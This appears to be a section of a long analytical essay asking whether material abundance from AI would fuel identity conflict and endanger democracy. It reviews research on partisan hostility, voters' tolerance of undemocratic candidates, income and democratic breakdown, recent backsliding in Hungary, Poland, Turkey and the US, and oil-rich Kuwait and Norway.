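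In the United States, nearly all of the change is in how people feel about the other side. Ratings of other parties fell by 6.2 points a decade, more than the gap grew, so Americans must also have come to like their own party slightly less. *In-Party Love, Out-Party Hate, and Affective Polarization in Twelve Established Democracies* (Garzia and Ferreira da Silva, 2025) has since tracked these two feelings separately over a longer period, using 143 elections between 1961 and 2022. It cites earlier work showing that dislike of the other party has come to drive American polarization more than attachment to one's own.

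To look for causes, Boxell and his co-authors ranked the twelve countries by how fast hostility had changed and compared that ranking with rankings for possible causes. Hostility did not rise faster where inequality, trade, online news or the foreign-born share of the population had grown faster, but it tended to rise faster where the non-white share had. The ranking for elite polarization, meaning how far apart the parties' politicians stand, matched most closely.

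A match as close as the one with elite polarization would arise by chance about 1 percent of the time, but the main comparison covered eight possible causes. In eight independent tries, at least one match that close would arise by chance about one time in twelve. The causation could also run the other way, with politicians moving apart because their supporters have come to dislike each other. The finding fits the third step, in which parties harden their demands, but it isn't evidence that prosperity made them do so.

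### Unemployment, inequality and cultural disputes

Gidron, Adams and Horne compared twenty Western countries, using more than eighty election surveys from 1996 to 2017. The United States was only slightly more polarized than the typical country, though its polarization had risen faster than in most of the others. Greece, Portugal and Spain were more polarized, while the Netherlands and most of Scandinavia were much less so.

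An earlier version of the research, *How Ideology, Economics and Institutions Shape Affective Polarization in Democratic Polities*, scored countries from 0 to 10 by how much partisans disliked other parties. Spain scored 7.34 and Greece 7.21. The Netherlands, which is richer than either and has a strong safety net, scored 5.03, which means the average Dutch partisan felt neutral about other parties. If material comfort increased hostility, one would expect roughly the opposite pattern.

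Unemployment was the most consistent economic influence on partisan hostility. Hostility was higher in countries with more unemployment, and it rose within a country when unemployment rose. An increase in the unemployment rate from 3.2 to 10.7 percent was associated with about half a point more dislike. In Greece, the rate rose from 9.6 percent in 2009 to 24.4 percent in 2012, which implies an increase of about one point. The actual dislike score rose by 1.3 points, from 6.55 to 7.85.

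The evidence on inequality is weaker. Partisans were more hostile in more unequal countries, but other differences between countries could explain this. Gidron and colleagues could not show that hostility rose when inequality did, partly because inequality changes slowly, and the twelve-country study found no such link either.

The findings on unemployment support the rival view that insecurity drives identity conflict. They do not show whether unemployment does so by making people worry about money, which a guaranteed income could fix, or by taking away their social standing, as Fukuyama would expect.

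One result supports the claim that abundance could intensify identity conflict. Hostility rose when party leaders moved apart on cultural issues, such as immigration, race and national identity, but not when they moved apart on economic ones. Politics might therefore become angrier if parties stopped arguing about taxes and argued only about culture. Gidron and colleagues were careful not to claim that the cultural disputes caused the hostility.

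Gidron, Adams and colleagues later tested this in a survey experiment with 11,001 people in ten countries (*Beyond Observational Relationships*, 2025). They asked some people to describe how parties disagree about culture, others to describe how they disagree about the economy, and the rest to describe a holiday they would like to take. Everyone then said how much they trusted supporters of opposing parties to do what is right for the country.

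Thinking about either kind of dispute lowered trust by a similar, very small amount, about 0.04 to 0.06 standard deviations. In the group that wrote about culture, distrust was concentrated among people on the right who brought up immigration. People who wrote about other cultural issues trusted their opponents about as much as the holiday group did. The immigration result is less secure because the researchers did not assign people to mention immigration, although they compared those who did with similar members of the holiday group.

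A brief writing task also can't reproduce decades of political argument. But the experiment is evidence against the idea that cultural disputes always cause more hostility than economic ones. That may depend largely on whether the cultural disputes include immigration.

### Voters who keep an undemocratic candidate

The fourth step concerns what people will tolerate from their own side. Direct questions about democracy reveal little, so Graham and Svolik (2020), in *Democracy in America?*, asked 1,691 Americans to choose between pairs of invented candidates for a state legislature. Each profile listed the candidate's age, sex, race, job, experience, party and positions on two policies, plus one more item about their record or views.

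That last item was usually harmless, such as having served on a committee that sets the legislature's schedule. But in some pairs, one candidate had violated a democratic principle, such as by supporting the closure of polling stations in areas that favoured the other party, or by saying that the governor should ignore rulings by judges whom the other party had appointed. Graham and Svolik assigned these items at random, so they could measure how many votes candidates lost because of each one. A week or more earlier, most of the same people had correctly identified such acts as undemocratic, so ignorance does not explain the results.

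An undemocratic item reduced a candidate's share of the vote by 11.7 points, from 50 percent to 38.3 percent. In pairs that resembled real elections, where the candidates held positions typical of their parties, the loss was only 3.5 points.

When the undemocratic candidate came from the respondent's own party, support for that party fell from 63.1 to 54.8 percent, so only about 13 percent of those who would otherwise have backed their own party abandoned it. Respondents were stricter with the other party, and about 34 percent of those who would otherwise have crossed party lines changed their minds if its candidate was undemocratic. Democrats and Republicans applied this double standard about equally. Respondents also punished candidates more for extramarital affairs or underpaying taxes than for undermining democracy.

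Graham and Svolik explain these choices with a model. A voter's satisfaction with a candidate, u, is

u = −Σ αₖ(xₖ − cₖ)² − δM

Here xₖ is the voter's position on issue k, cₖ is the candidate's position, and αₖ is the weight the voter gives the issue. M is 1 if the candidate is undemocratic and 0 if not, and δ is how much the voter minds a candidate being undemocratic.

Suppose there is one issue with a weight of 1, and positions on it run from 0 (left) to 1 (right). The left candidate stands at 0.2, the right candidate at 0.8, and δ, the penalty for being undemocratic, is 0.12. If both candidates are democratic, everyone above 0.5 votes for the right candidate. If the right candidate becomes undemocratic, voters between 0.5 and 0.6 switch to the left candidate. For a voter at 0.6, the right candidate's advantage on policy is 0.4² − 0.2² = 0.12, which equals the penalty. If voters gave the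 issue twice the weight, only those between 0.5 and 0.55 would switch. Fewer would also switch if the candidates moved further apart.

In the experiment, an undemocratic candidate lost 12.9 points among voters who saw little difference between the candidates' policies, but only about 3 points among those who saw the largest differences.

In the same model, abundance could make some voters more loyal to an undemocratic candidate and others less. Take a religious man with a modest income. The right's religious policy is worth 0.3 more to him than the left's, but the left's tax policy is worth 0.25 more to him than the right's. He prefers the right by only 0.05, so he would desert an undemocratic right-wing candidate. If abundance made taxes irrelevant to him, he would prefer the right by 0.3 and would stay. But a rich man who gains 0.1 from the right on each issue would become willing to leave,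 because his preference for the right would fall from 0.2 to 0.1.

Abundance would therefore weaken this protection where class divisions cut across moral ones, and strengthen it where the two coincide. If voters also gave values more weight, as the luxury-goods model predicts, both men would become more tolerant of undemocratic candidates.

A real election gave a similar result. In May 2017, the night before a special election for Montana's US House seat, the Republican candidate, Greg Gianforte, assaulted a reporter who had asked him about health care. Many Montanans had already voted by absentee ballot and could not react. Graham and Svolik compared how support for the Republican candidate had changed since 2016 among absentee and election-day voters. Voters punished Gianforte by crossing party lines only in politically moderate precincts, and he won by 50.2 to 44.1 percent. However, an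 assault on one reporter is a mild test of the fourth step, since voters could blame it on bad temper and see no threat to the free press.

### Whether dislike is the cause

Neither the experiment nor the Montana election shows that voters kept supporting undemocratic candidates because they disliked the other party. They may have wanted their own side's policies. To find out whether dislike matters, researchers have to change it and see what else changes.

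Broockman, Kalla and Westwood (2023), in *Does Affective Polarization Undermine Democratic Norms or Accountability?*, tested the effects of partisan hostility in five experiments with 12,341 Americans. Their main method was a game for money in which the other player, supposedly a supporter of the opposing party, was either generous or stingy. The experiments shifted people's partisan feelings by as much as affective polarization had changed in about three decades. But they didn't change people's support for democratic norms or their reactions to information about their own representatives in Congress. Only people's answers to general questions about personal relations changed.

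If dislike alone made people tolerate rule-breaking, such a large shift should have had some effect. One possible objection is that a pleasant game can change a thermometer rating in a few minutes without changing beliefs built up over many years.

An experiment published in 2026 had more effect outside the United States. Berntzen, Harteveld and colleagues surveyed about 18,000 people in nine democracies in 2022. They told a third of them that supporters of their favourite and least favourite parties had a lot in common, and asked them to list at least three similarities. This made people feel 3 to 10 points warmer toward supporters of their least favourite party in Britain, Poland, Germany, Sweden and Italy, and probably in the United States. It had no such effect in France, Spain or Brazil.

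In Britain, Poland, Germany and Sweden, the exercise also made people less willing to discriminate against opponents, and more supportive of opponents' democratic rights or of compromise with them. Berntzen told the University of Bergen that too much polarization is therefore dangerous, but the results justify a more limited conclusion, because Americans' views on democracy did not improve and some Italians' answers became less democratic. Across the whole sample, people also remained just as willing to excuse rule-breaking by politicians, the attitude the fourth step depends on.

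In the largest test, published in 2024, Jan Voelkel and colleagues compared 25 short treatments on more than 30,000 Americans. Almost all reduced hostility toward the other party, but only six reduced support for undemocratic practices. Hostility fell most when treatments introduced people to likeable supporters of the other party or stressed an identity both sides shared. Support for undemocratic practices fell most when treatments corrected false beliefs about the other side or showed what happens when a democracy collapses.

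### Fear of what the other side will do

The megastudy's results suggest that people tolerate breaches of the rules more because of what they think their opponents will do than because they dislike them. The political scientists Jennifer McCoy and Murat Somer, quoted by Gidron, Adams and Horne, argue that the danger comes when citizens see the opposing party as a threat to the nation or to their way of life. A 2016 American essay compared that year's presidential election to Flight 93, whose passengers attacked their hijackers on 11 September 2001. It argued that Republicans had to charge the cockpit or die. A reader who believed this would excuse almost anything, even if they didn't dislike Democrats as people. Many Sinhalese felt a similar fear in 1956, when they thought their language might disappear.

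The political scientist Larry Bartels found that such fears were common among Republicans. In a January 2020 survey, most agreed that the traditional American way of life was disappearing so fast that people might have to use force to save it. Bartels compared six possible sources of this and other undemocratic views, including dislike of Democrats, enthusiasm for Donald Trump and economic conservatism. The best predictor by far was what he called ethnic antagonism, which included worries about the political power of immigrants, Black Americans and Latinos, and about their claims on government resources. He discussed this finding in an interview with the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank.

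Bartels studied only one party, and a survey like this cannot prove what caused the views it recorded. But his findings support the distinction between disliking a party and fearing for one's group. Abundance might ease worry about government resources, but it would not ease worry about who holds power.

People may also support breaking the rules because they expect their opponents to break them first. Suppose a voter values fair elections at 80, permanent rule by her own party at 60 and permanent rule by the other party at 0. If she trusts her opponents, she prefers fair elections. But if she thinks there is a 40 percent chance that playing fair would let them take power for good, fair play is worth only 48 to her (60 percent of 80), and she would rather her own party seized power. She would make the same choice whenever she put that chance above 25 percent, even though she values fair elections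 most.

If part of her fear is material, abundance could reduce it. She might value permanent rule by the other party at 40 instead of 0 if she knew she would be comfortable under any government. She would then want her own party to break the rules only if she thought the chance of a takeover was above 50 percent. But if she fears for her religion, material comfort might change nothing.

Alia Braley and colleagues found evidence of this kind of reasoning in 2023. Americans in both parties overestimated how willing the other side's supporters were to undermine democracy, and those who feared this most were more willing to undermine it themselves. People who were told what their opponents had actually said became more committed to democratic rules. The megastudy included a version of this treatment, which was among the most effective at reducing support for undemocratic practices.

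This is the best evidence that fear causes people to tolerate breaches of democratic norms, because when the researchers changed people's beliefs, their attitudes changed too. But correcting people's beliefs works as a remedy only if the fear is exaggerated. Where a party has tried to overturn an election, accurate information about its leaders could make its opponents more afraid.

The voting system may affect how much people fear defeat. In the United States, Britain, Canada, France and Australia, each seat in the main legislative chamber goes to a single winner. Gidron, Adams and Horne found that partisans in these countries dislike other parties more than partisans do in countries with proportional representation, where parties win seats in line with their share of the vote and often have to govern together. Partisans in the single-winner countries also like their own parties less, so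 the usual measure of affective polarization, the gap between people's ratings of their own party and of other parties, is no larger there.

### Support for political violence

Gidron, Adams and Horne cite a US survey in which 40 percent of Democrats and Republicans agreed that people in the other party were "downright evil". In a June 2018 poll, 31 percent of respondents expected a US civil war within five years. No civil war came, so answers like these may express anger or gloom more than a considered forecast.

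Answers to survey questions about violence are also easy to misinterpret. Sean Westwood and colleagues showed in 2022 that vague wording and inattentive respondents had inflated earlier estimates of Americans' support for partisan violence. The median of those estimates was 18.5 percent. When the researchers described specific acts and accounted for inattention, the median fell to 2.9 percent.

More recent polls still use vague questions, but they can show change over time. In September 2025, after the assassination of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk, a Marist poll for NPR and PBS found that 30 percent of Americans thought people might have to resort to violence to get the country back on track, up from 19 percent in April 2024. The question didn't specify the kind of violence or its targets, so the 30 percent doesn't measure how many people would approve of a killing. The increase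 is harder to dismiss, although some of it may reflect alarm at recent events.

Making people like their opponents more may not reduce support for violence. In the nine-country experiment, people who came to feel warmer toward the other side were no less supportive of aggression against it, perhaps because few had supported aggression to begin with. Five of the megastudy's 25 treatments reduced support for partisan violence, but only slightly. Even if only 3 percent of American adults support violence, that is more than seven million people. Very few of them would attack anyone, but a handful of attacks can give each side more reason to fear the other.

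## National income and the survival of democracies

In the second half of the twentieth century, democracies fell more often in poor countries than in rich ones. The opposite should have happened if wealth fed identity conflict and identity conflict destroyed democracy. This pattern is the best evidence against that argument as a whole, but what it implies for the future depends on why wealth protected democracies in that period.

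### Breakdowns between 1950 and 1990

The sociologist Seymour Martin Lipset pointed out in 1959 that rich countries are more often democratic than poor ones. Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi (1997) gave two possible reasons in *Modernization*. Dictatorships might turn into democracies as they grow richer. Or democracies might appear at any income level, for example after a lost war or a dictator's death, but last only in rich countries.

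To find out, they classified the governments of 135 countries between about 1950 and 1990 as democracies or dictatorships, leaving out six countries that earned at least half their income from oil. They then counted how often each kind of regime fell at each level of income per person. The table gives the results for democracies, with incomes in 1985 dollars adjusted for price differences between countries.

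| Income per person | Years of democracy | Breakdowns | Risk per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to $1,000 | 72 | 9 | 12.5% |
| $1,001–2,000 | 245 | 14 | 5.7% |
| $2,001–3,000 | 184 | 7 | 3.8% |
| $3,001–4,000 | 150 | 5 | 3.3% |
| $4,001–5,000 | 107 | 2 | 1.9% |
| $5,001–6,000 | 113 | 1 | 0.9% |
| $6,001–7,000 | 121 | 1 | 0.8% |
| Above $7,000 | 619 | 0 | 0% |

A democracy in the poorest group of countries had an expected lifespan of eight years. Argentina was the richest country to lose its democracy, with an income of $6,055 per person in 1975, the year before a military coup. Above that level, 32 democracies lasted a combined 736 years without a breakdown.

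Przeworski and Limongi found little evidence that growth turns dictatorships into democracies. Boix and Stokes (2003) dispute that finding, but the dispute matters less here because the claim about abundance concerns countries that are already democratic.

In the year after their economies shrank or stood still, 5.2 percent of democracies fell, compared with 1.6 percent after growth. This supports the rival view that insecurity is the real threat. But democracies with incomes above $7,000 per person went through a combined 107 years without growth, and none fell. A rich democracy might therefore survive even a painful transition to an AI economy.

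In *Capitalism, Development, and Democracy*, Przeworski (2004) extended the count to 1999. By then, rich democracies had lasted a combined total of about 1,000 years without a breakdown, while about seventy poorer ones had collapsed. Even if each year were an independent test, this record would be compatible with a risk of 0.3 percent a year, or about a one in four chance of a breakdown over a century. The years are not fully independent, since many of these countries were allies of the United States during the Cold War.

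### Why wealth might protect democracy

The Social Science Research Council's *Anxieties of Democracy and Distribution* quotes Lipset's own explanation, which was that in a rich enough country it does not matter very much which side is in power. Przeworski and Limongi sketched a more precise version, in which a group that has lost an election can either accept the result and keep part of the national income or fight to become dictator and take all of it. The richer people are, the less they gain from extra consumption, so taking everything is less tempting. Rich countries also take longer to rebuild what the fighting destroys.

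Whether seizing power is less tempting in a rich country depends on how much the winners would gain. Suppose a person's satisfaction equals the natural logarithm of their yearly income, so doubling their income adds 0.69. An extra $1,000 a year then adds 0.69 for someone on $1,000, but only 0.01 for someone on $100,000. If that is all a dictator can offer each supporter, few people in the rich country will risk a fight for it. But a rich country also has more to seize. If taking power would double the winners' incomes in both countries, it would add 0.69 in each, and wealth would not protect democracy.

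Przeworski's later model solves this problem by making a failed coup worse for its supporters in rich countries. In it, owners of capital would like the army to take over and protect them from redistribution. If the coup fails, they lose income and enjoy what remains less, because they now have to work for a living. Przeworski warned that this last assumption was crucial.

For example, suppose a successful coup doubles the owners' incomes, while a failed one halves them and also reduces the satisfaction they get from their remaining income by a tenth.

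| | Income of $1,000 | Income of $100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction under democracy | 6.91 | 11.51 |
| After a successful coup | 7.60 | 12.21 |
| After a failed coup | 5.59 | 9.74 |
| Chance of success needed | 65% | 72% |

At an income of $1,000, a successful coup adds 0.69 and a failed one subtracts 1.31. A coup is therefore worth attempting only if its chance of success is above 65 percent (the loss from failure divided by the sum of the gain and the loss). At $100,000, success still adds 0.69 but failure subtracts 1.78, so the chance must be above 72 percent.

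The required chance keeps rising with income, so the theory predicts that abundance would eventually make democracy nearly safe. In this example the required chance rises slowly, reaching only 76 percent at $10 million a year. The same reasoning applies to workers who might start a revolution. In *Democracy as an equilibrium* (2005), Przeworski concludes that rich countries can also redistribute more income than poor ones without endangering democracy.

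### When the prize is not income

In these models, people seize power to increase their income. In an identity conflict, they may instead seize it to make their religion or language official, and that goal need not matter less to them as they get richer.

In the earlier example of two language communities, the demotion of their language hurt people as much as having their income halved twice, a loss of 1.39 on the logarithmic scale. Suppose the owners in the coup example belong to the community whose language was demoted, and a successful coup would restore its status. Success would then add 2.08 on that scale instead of 0.69. The chance of success they need to justify a coup falls from 65 to 39 percent at $1,000, and from 72 to 46 percent at $100,000.

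If the dispute exists at both levels of income, wealth still gives some protection. The conclusion reverses if the dispute enters politics only as the country grows rich, as the second step of the claim about abundance implies. A poor country without a language dispute is then safer than a rich country with one, because a coup needs a 65 percent chance of success in the first and only 46 percent in the second. Even a much smaller stake, one that people valued as much as a 27 percent rise in income, would cancel the protection from becoming a hundred times richer. The exact figures depend on the invented cost of failure, but wealth adds so little protection in this model that a modest new stake can outweigh it.

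AI could also remove the penalty for failure that the model's result depends on. The defeated owners are worse off partly because they have to take jobs. If machines did all the work, nobody would have to take a job, and the required chance of success would be 50 percent at every income, or 25 percent with the language at stake. Other penalties for failure, such as prison, would remain.

On the other hand, stakes that money cannot replace can protect democracy as well as threaten it, because people may value democracy for its own sake. *Income and the eventual rise of democracy* (Debowicz et al., 2025) models citizens who value their political rights apart from any material benefit. Inglehart's finding that people who grow up secure care more about free speech and participation gives some reason to expect this. If the owners in the example valued living in a democracy as much as the status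 of their language, they would lose something by seizing power even if they succeeded. At $100,000, the coup would then need an 82 percent chance of success.

### Whether income is the cause

Wealth may not protect democracy. Something in a country's past, such as how its rulers shared power centuries ago, might have made it both rich and democratic. *Income and Democracy* (Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues, 2008) tested this by comparing each country with its own past. Countries whose incomes grew faster did not become more democratic than others. The same economists report in *Reevaluating the Modernization Hypothesis* that high income does not prevent democracies from falling either.

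If they are right, Switzerland's democracy is stable because of its history, and great wealth from AI would not make democracy as stable in a country with a different past. But their method works poorly for the countries that matter most here. Switzerland has been democratic since 1945 without interruption, so comparing it with its own recent past cannot show whether wealth kept it democratic.

In *Democracy, Development and the International System*, Carles Boix defends the link between income and democracy, reporting that income alone correctly predicts whether a country was democratic in 76 percent of cases since the Second World War. That accuracy does not prove that income causes democracy, but according to Daniel Treisman's *Is democracy in danger?* (2021), Boix also tried to isolate the effect of income and found that it was real. Treisman adds that the debate continues.

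Treisman's estimates show why it is hard to tell whether income itself protects democracy. In his basic model, which uses data going back to the nineteenth century, each doubling of income is associated with about a one-third lower risk of democratic breakdown. When he added measures of inequality, oil income and the state's administrative capacity, the effect of income was no longer statistically clear. Rich states are usually well run, so the data can hardly separate the effects of wealth and good administration. If competent courts and civil servants, rather than wealth itself, protect democracy, abundance would help only as long as a country kept them.

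### Turkey, Hungary, Poland and the United States

Since 2010, democracy has weakened or failed in several countries richer than Argentina was in 1975. Argentina's income per person that year was about $12,700 in the 2011 prices Treisman uses. By his figures, Turkey's was about $19,000 when its democracy failed by one measure in 2018, and Hungary's was about $26,000 when its democracy failed by two other measures that same year. The highest income at which a democracy has failed has therefore roughly doubled, which suggests that no fixed level of income makes a democracy safe.

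Coups have also become rare, and backsliding under elected governments is now the usual threat to democracy. Przeworski's theory, in which wealth deters leaders by giving them more to lose if they fail, fits this threat less well because leaders who fail at backsliding usually lose little. A general who fails to seize power may go to prison, but a prime minister who fails to take over a court can usually stay in office and try again.

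The main source of recent figures is the Varieties of Democracy project, or V-Dem, at the University of Gothenburg. Its experts rate each country's elections, freedoms and checks on the executive, and the project combines their ratings into a liberal democracy index from 0 to 1. In *Democracy Report 2026*, Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026) count 87 democracies and 92 autocracies at the end of 2025. Autocratization, their term for a substantial decline in democracy, was under way in 44 countries. Of these, 28 had been democracies when the decline began, and 15 of those had since become autocracies.

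Turkey no longer appears among the 44 because its decline has ended in a stable autocracy. Recep Tayyip Erdoğan's party won power in 2002 after a financial crisis, and his most loyal supporters were religious voters whom the secular elite had long looked down on. In 2023 he won re-election even though annual inflation had passed 80 percent the previous autumn. This is some of the best evidence that identity can matter more to voters than inflation, though most of the media also supported him and he raised pensions and public wages before the vote.

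Hungary's score has fallen by 0.451 since 2009, the largest fall among countries whose decline did not follow a recent improvement. V-Dem has classed it since 2018 as an electoral autocracy, a country whose multiparty elections are not free and fair enough to count as democratic. But in April 2026 Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, lost the election to Tisza, led by the former Fidesz insider Péter Magyar. Tisza won two-thirds of the seats, enough to change the constitution, and Orbán conceded. Hungarians could therefore still vote out their government, although Fidesz had tilted the contest heavily in its own favour.

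Poland fits the claim about abundance better than the other three do. The Law and Justice party governed from 2015 to 2023, a period of mostly strong growth, low unemployment and generous new child benefits. It took control of the constitutional court and public television, and campaigned as the defender of the Catholic nation against migrants and what it called LGBT ideology. But conflict over values also helped to remove it from power. Huge protests followed the constitutional court's ban on most abortions in 2020, and many young women voted for the opposition in 2023.

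V-Dem now counts Poland among the countries recovering from democratic decline. The recovery is incomplete because presidents allied with Law and Justice have been able to veto the new government's court reforms. In 2025 the party's candidate, Karol Nawrocki, narrowly won the presidency.

In its data for 2025, V-Dem classed the United States as an electoral democracy rather than a liberal democracy for the first time in more than fifty years. According to Pew Research Center, the country's score of 0.57 was its lowest since 1965. Since 2000, only six countries have had a larger fall in one year, five of them after military coups and one after a president seized extra powers. The measure of Congress's power to restrain the president fell by a third, but the scores for elections hardly changed.

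### Treisman's case that the danger is overstated

Before that fall, Treisman had argued that warnings about rich democracies were exaggerated. He published a revised version of the argument as *How Great is the Current Danger to Democracy?* (2023). Many countries that became democratic after 1974 were fairly poor, and all of them were new to democracy, so some were bound to fail. Using only income and state capacity, his model predicted 22 breakdowns between 2000 and 2018 on one widely used measure, exactly the number that occurred. On V-Dem's measure, it predicted 19 breakdowns, but 40 occurred.

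He estimated the chance that American democracy would break down at 0.04 percent a year, using income, growth, years of democracy and other characteristics. By the same method, German democracy in 1932 was 115 times as likely to fail. The American economy would have to shrink by about 62 percent in a year for the country's democracy to face the risk that Chile's faced in 1972, the year before its coup. Apart from foreign occupations, no democracy had failed at an income above about $26,000 per person or after more than 52 years. The United States had an income of about $55,000 per person and, on the same measure, two centuries of democracy.

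The American decline in 2025 does not refute this, because Treisman estimated the risk that the country would stop being a democracy, and V-Dem still counts it as one. Stanford FSI's *The Global Democratic Decline Revisited*, a summary of one of his talks, reports that he considered an erosion in quality "still quite plausible". But his estimates vary widely between measures. A risk of 0.04 percent a year adds up to about 2 percent over fifty years. He put the chance that Freedom House, an American monitoring group, would stop rating the country "free" at 0.6 percent a year, or about 26 percent over fifty years.

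Treisman's model also omits social polarization, which is central to the claim about abundance, because he found no measure he trusted that covered enough countries and years. One measure he considered rated the United States in 2020 as more polarized than Rwanda in 1994, the year of the genocide. His low estimates therefore describe a typical rich, old democracy and don't account for its level of identity conflict. He also noted that few such democracies have gone through a change like the forecast loss of a majority by the largest racial group in the United States.

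Treisman has since discussed Donald Trump's second term in *Trump's Push for Executive Aggrandizement Puts Democratic Resilience to the Test*, an interview with the European Center for Populism Studies. Asked about Trump's threats against broadcasters and comedians, he saw many parallels with modern autocracies that rely more on controlling information than on open repression. He recalled that Vladimir Putin took offence at a television comedy show in the early 2000s.

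### What moved voters in Hungary and the United States

Orbán came to power in Hungary in 2010 because the Socialist government was discredited, not because of identity appeals. The government had needed an international bailout in 2008, and its former prime minister had admitted on a leaked recording that the party had lied to voters about the economy. Orbán's party, Fidesz, won 53 percent of the vote and two-thirds of the seats. It then rewrote the electoral rules, and in 2014 it won two-thirds of the seats again with only 45 percent of the vote.

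Identity became more important after Fidesz took office. The party had been losing support when large numbers of refugees reached Hungary in 2015, and it recovered while campaigning against migration. Later it campaigned against gay and transgender rights. By then its allies controlled much of the media, so nobody can say how many votes the message would have won in a fair contest.

These appeals failed to save Fidesz in 2026. Inflation had passed 25 percent in early 2023, the highest rate in the European Union, and the economy had barely grown since. Magyar campaigned on corruption, hospitals and the cost of living. He is also a conservative who largely stayed out of disputes over gay rights and took a hard line on migration, so voters could remove Orbán without giving up their views on the nation. Graham and Svolik's experiment suggests that voters are most willing to punish undemocratic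 leaders when they have that option. Hungarians probably wanted a new government because of prices and corruption, and felt safe choosing one because of Magyar's politics.

In the United States, Trump's return to power in 2024 owed much to inflation, which had been high around the world. Governing parties lost support in nearly every rich democracy that voted that year. Trump was the challenger, so an incumbent's advantage cannot explain his win. In exit polls, about a third of American voters named the economy as their most important issue and about one in nine named immigration, and both groups voted heavily for Trump. These answers may understate the role of identity, because people who already support a party tend to describe the economy in ways that favour that party.

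The votes of people who wanted cheaper groceries help to explain why Trump won, but those people did not necessarily want a weaker Congress. Their votes also do not explain why Republican lawmakers resisted him so little afterwards. Identity may do more to explain their lack of resistance, since many of those lawmakers depend on committed partisans for their nominations, and Bartels found that ethnic antagonism was the best predictor of undemocratic views among Republicans. *The Crisis of American Democracy in Historical Context* lists four known threats to democracy: conflict over who belongs in the political community, polarization, high and rising economic inequality, and the growth of executive power. All four were present in the United States in 2025, so the American case cannot show what identity conflict would do in a country where abundance had removed the inequality.

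## Kuwait and Norway: states that live on oil income

Przeworski and Limongi's count of democratic breakdowns excludes countries that earned at least half their income from oil. These countries are the nearest existing examples of abundance that does not depend on most people's work. Political scientists call a state a rentier state if it lives mainly on income from a resource rather than on taxing its people's work. Hossein Mahdavy applied the idea to Iran in 1970, and Hazem Beblawi and Giacomo Luciani extended it to the Arab world in the 1980s. In their theory, a ruler who needs no taxes can buy support with benefits, and people who pay no taxes have less leverage to demand a say in government.

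Kuwait fits the definition well. Norway has even more oil money but still taxes its people heavily.

### Who gets the money

The IMF's *Kuwait 2025 Article IV Consultation* (2026) puts Kuwait's GDP at $156.6 billion in 2025, or about $31,000 per resident. But most residents are foreign workers who have no claim on the oil wealth. The Times Kuwait's *Kuwait population rises to 5.23 million as expat numbers surge* reports 1.56 million citizens at the end of 2025, about 30 percent of the population. Divided among citizens alone, GDP would be about $100,000 each. The same calculation for Norway gives a similar figure, although citizens of neither country receive that much.

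| | Kuwait | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| GDP per resident, 2025 | about $31,000 | about $90,000 |
| Sovereign fund, end of 2025 | about $1 trillion | about $2 trillion |
| Fund per person | $640,000 per citizen | over $350,000 per resident |
| Personal income tax | none | yes |
| Share of workers in public jobs | about 80 percent of employed citizens | about 30 percent of all workers |

Kuwaitis receive much of their share of the oil income as government salaries. A government job pays 40 to 60 percent more than a comparable private one, with shorter hours and better security. Energy subsidies cost 7 percent of GDP in 2024. The state also provides housing plots and interest-free loans, although more than 105,000 families are still waiting. Kuwait is therefore not evidence of how people would behave with an income and no job, because the government distributes oil income to most working citizens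 by giving them jobs.

These figures date from before the war with Iran, which began in February 2026 and disrupted exports through the Strait of Hormuz. According to EconoTimes' *IMF Forecasts Double-Digit 2026 GDP Contractions in Four Oil Exporters* (2026), the IMF expected in October that Kuwait's economy would shrink by 16.7 percent in 2026 and grow by 17.1 percent in 2027. Kuwait is very rich, but its income can be precarious because its oil exports all leave through the strait.

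### Kuwait's parliament

Kuwait has had an elected National Assembly for most of the time since 1963. Its 50 elected members could question ministers, force them out and vote on the budget. But the emir appointed the government, and ministers also voted in the assembly. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *BTI 2026 Country Report Kuwait* (2026) reports that the assembly had no oversight of the sovereign fund. Voters could never replace the government, so Kuwait was not a full democracy, and its recent history is not an example of oil wealth destroying one.

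On 10 May 2024, five weeks after an election, Kuwait's emir, Mishal al-Ahmad al-Sabah, dissolved the assembly and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years. International IDEA's *Kuwait's Emir dissolves parliament and suspends part of the Constitution* (2024) notes that the decree left no clear way to restore the assembly. The emir and his cabinet now make laws by decree.

ABC News' *Kuwait's emir dissolves parliament again, amid political gridlock in oil-rich nation* reports that the emir blamed political deadlock and the spread of corruption. He also objected to the assembly's influence over the choice of crown prince. Brown (2024) confirms the deadlock in *Kuwait in Suspended Animation*, describing a system in which too many people could block a decision and hardly anyone could carry one through. But he adds that the old divisions over Arab nationalism, Islamism and sect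 had become less pronounced. The emir dissolved the assembly while those identity conflicts were easing, which is evidence against the idea that they destroyed it.

Earlier emirs had suspended the assembly in 1976 and 1986. Both times the ruling family eventually restored the constitution unchanged, under pressure from Kuwaitis and, the second time, from the United States.

### The withdrawal of citizenship

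Under Kuwait's Nationality Law of 1959, people who had settled there before 1920 and stayed were citizens by origin. Townspeople could prove this with property deeds and birth certificates, but Bedouin herders often had no papers. Some later became naturalised citizens, with fewer political rights. Others got no citizenship. They and their descendants are known as Bidoon, from the Arabic for "without". Bertelsmann Stiftung estimates that there are 80,000 to 110,000 of them.

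In March 2024 Kuwait's government began revoking citizenship. New Lines Magazine's *Kuwait Is Stripping Its People of Citizenship at an Unprecedented Rate* cites an independent tracker of the official gazette that had counted 71,059 cases by 15 April 2026, equal to 4.6 percent of citizens. An anonymous Kuwaiti academic told the magazine that the total might be 250,000 to 300,000, including wives, children and grandchildren whose citizenship depended on a relative's. The official count of citizens fell by only about 5,000 in 2025, and births could not plausibly have offset losses as large as the academic's estimate. If the estimate is right, many of those dependants must still have been on the register.

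Kuwait continued to withdraw citizenship after the war. The gazette listed another 2,192 people in June without giving specific legal grounds, according to The National's *Kuwait revokes citizenship of more than 2000 people in latest crackdown* (2026). Arab Times' *Kuwait Revokes Citizenship of 33 Individuals* (2026) reports further withdrawals on 6 December.

Officials say they are looking for people who obtained citizenship by fraud or hold a second nationality, which Kuwait forbids. Yet New Lines Magazine found that most of those affected had become citizens legally. The largest group was foreign-born women who had given up their original nationality after marrying Kuwaiti men. Between 12 December 2024 and 8 February 2025, 31,703 of them lost their citizenship. Others were the children of Kuwaiti mothers and foreign fathers, or people the state had naturalised for exceptional service,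 including a well-known singer. The interior minister said artists had already been paid for their work.

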